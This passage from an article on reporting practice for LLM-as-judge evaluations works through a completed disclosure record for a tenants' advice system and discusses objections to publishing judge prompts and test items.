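| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 57% |

All four figures describe the same judge and the same answers. "A won 70% of comparisons" would be accurate and badly misleading.

Output parsing turns the judge's text into a label. The adviser's program reads the last line and expects one word. If 60 of 2,000 outputs had no valid last line and the program counted them as failures, the pass rate would drop from 66% to about 64%. The drop would be larger for a system whose answers more often led the judge to ramble or stop early, so readers need the number of parsing failures for each system and the rule for handling them. Some judges need more processing. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study that converted the model's probabilities for the words "1" and "2" into a preference score, which could not be reproduced from the prompt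 alone.

The record should state how many prompts the evaluators tried, what results each gave, and whether they measured the final agreement on new answers. Choosing the best of several prompts can inflate the agreement rate by chance. With 200 labelled answers, an agreement rate of 82% has a standard error of 2.7 points. If ten prompts each had a true agreement rate of 82% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 86% on those answers. The real effect would be smaller because prompts for the same model tend to make overlapping errors.

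A report should include who the human annotators were, what instructions they had and how the evaluators resolved disagreements. Readers need these details to interpret a figure such as "82% agreement with humans", which depends on the panel. The report should also include whether the annotators saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, since this can inflate agreement.

The four counts from the calibration set let readers calculate any measure of agreement they prefer, as well as the judge's sensitivity, specificity and bias. Finally, the record should give the corrected estimate and its interval beside the raw score. The adviser's raw score of 66% is just outside the corrected interval, so the raw score alone would mislead readers.

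### A completed record

The record below is for the tenants' adviser. The model name, dates, settings and trial results are invented, and the other figures come from the running example or follow from it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and task | Tenants' adviser, release of 2 November 2026. The judge grades single answers as CORRECT or INCORRECT. |
| Prompt | Full template and three completed examples in the supplement. No system prompt. |
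| Rubric | An answer is correct if it recommends a lawful course of action and makes no false statement about the tenant's rights. Length and tone do not count. |
| Judge | judge-model-2026-09-15, through the provider's programming interface, 16–17 November 2026. Separate call for each answer. |
| Settings | Temperature 0, output limit 1,000 tokens. All default values in the supplement. |
| Runs | One per answer. Two further runs on 100 answers gave a different verdict for 3 of them. |
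| Order | One answer per call. The lawyer's reference answer always comes first. |
| Parsing | A program reads the last line. 11 of 2,200 outputs had no valid verdict, and one retry fixed each of them. |
| Tuning | Four prompts on 60 other answers, each with one human label. They matched 43, 46, 47 and 50 of the labels, and the team chose the last. The rubric did not change. |
| Human panel | Three housing lawyers with the same rubric and reference answers as the judge. They did not see its verdicts. |
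| Human labels | Random sample of 200 answers. All three lawyers labelled 100 of them and the majority decided. One lawyer labelled each of the others. |
| Human agreement | All three lawyers agreed on 68 of the 100 shared answers. Krippendorff's alpha 0.56. |
| Confusion table | Correct answers: 108 passed, 12 failed. Incorrect answers: 24 passed, 56 failed. |
| Replacement test | On the 100 shared answers, the judge passes the alt-test at an allowance of 0.2 and fails at 0.15. |
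| Result | Raw pass rate 66% on 2,000 further answers. Corrected estimate 60%, 95% interval 54.5% to 65.5% (PPI++, λ = 0.58). |
| Cost | 460 human labels at $5 and 2,651 verdicts at 2 cents: $2,353. |
| Open-weight alternative | None. Raw outputs and human labels are in the supplement. |

Counting everything in the cost entry reduces the judge's saving over people alone from $496 to $187 on this one system. The earlier figure assumed one label per answer and no tuning. An evaluation without a judge would also need extra labels to measure agreement between the lawyers, which would raise its cost from $1,540 to $2,540, but it would not need the 60 labels for choosing a prompt or the extra verdicts. A team that reused the prompt on later systems would spread the tuning cost and save more.

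The record leaves out most of Chehbouni and colleagues' questions about context. That seems acceptable for comparing two drafts of the adviser. If the team used the score to decide whether to give tenants the advice without a lawyer's review, it would have good reason to add the questions about harm.

### Objections to disclosure

The most common complaint about detailed reporting is the work it takes. Mei and colleagues accept that extra documentation takes time and that teams testing a new model every few days may reasonably put speed first. Conference page limits are another obstacle, and one reviewer in Korn and colleagues' survey found the lack of exact prompts disappointing but understandable because of them. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have rarely adopted forms that require manual entry, partly because teams duplicate each other's work. Their own system accepts incomplete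 records and shows readers what is missing, but gives no grades.

Reporting takes much less work if the evaluation software writes the record. The software already has the prompt, the settings, the date and every output, and the rest can go in a supplement. Automatic records would also reduce copying errors, which occur even in papers about careful reporting. Mei and colleagues include an example paragraph that reports 73% agreement between annotators on yes-or-no questions in their own study, but their methods section gives 81%. Reuel and colleagues mention 10 interviews in their abstract and 12 in the main text. Neither error affects the findings, but readers who have the raw labels can resolve such discrepancies themselves.

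Software can't recover decisions that nobody wrote down, such as why the team rejected a prompt. There is also little direct evidence that reporting standards improve research. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guideline makes studies easier to reproduce. The main reason to keep a short record is therefore that it lets readers find specific errors, and there is less reason to keep a very long one.

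A second worry is that published test questions will end up in training data, so that future models score well from memory. Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and putting canary strings, which are unique markers, in the published files. If a model later reproduces a canary string, its training data probably included the files, but the string doesn't prevent the leak. Keeping the whole test private offers more protection, but outsiders then have to trust its creators. Even then, a hosted judge's provider receives every item the judge grades.

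This objection applies much more to the test items than to the judge's prompt. The adviser's developers could publish the template, the rubric and a few sample questions while withholding the other questions and the lawyers' reference answers. They would also need to remove personal details from any tenants' questions they publish. Publishing the prompt may help someone write answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, but it also lets outsiders find and report those weaknesses.

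Companies may want to keep prompts secret for commercial reasons. Baltes and colleagues allow summaries and examples where confidentiality prevents full disclosure, but they distinguish the thing studied from the instrument used to study it. A paper about a secret product can still be a contribution, although a weaker one. They say that researchers must fully disclose their instruments, and a judge used to produce a study's scores is an instrument. Under this rule, researchers would have to disclose the judge's prompt even if the adviser remained secret.

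Nobody can rerun a closed model after it is retired, even with a perfect record of how it was used. It helps to run an open-weight judge on the same items as well, since others can keep a copy. It will not reproduce the closed judge's scores, but later researchers can compare it with both the old verdicts and the human labels. The human labels and raw outputs are worth saving even without an open-weight judge, because anyone can use them to recalculate the corrected estimate after the closed model is retired.

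Authors may also fear that reviewers will trust them less if they admit they used a language model. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure can have this effect. This fear may discourage honest reporting where disclosure is voluntary, which is a reason to apply the same rule to everyone.

### What venues and public bodies require

These standards are mostly recommendations, but the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science research, has a binding rule on a related matter. Its authorship policy, as Baltes and colleagues quote it, lets authors create content with generative AI but requires that this be "fully disclosed in the Work", and suggests the acknowledgements section for the disclosure. It is unclear whether a judge's verdicts count as created content, and a sentence in the acknowledgements would contain far less than the record described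 above.

Some conferences have reproducibility checklists, but Mei and colleagues note that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. The empirical standards of SIGSOFT, the ACM's software engineering group, had no guidance on research with language models when Korn and colleagues wrote their paper. Reuel and colleagues report contact with government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but do not describe any requirement.

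Enforcement currently depends largely on individual reviewers. Baltes and colleagues advise them to treat a missing version or prompt as a minor revision in most cases, and to consider rejection only if the gaps hide a deeper problem with the method. Korn and colleagues suggest adding the items to review forms so that every reviewer makes the same request. Requests may differ now, because nearly a third of the reviewers surveyed did not consider the full prompt essential.
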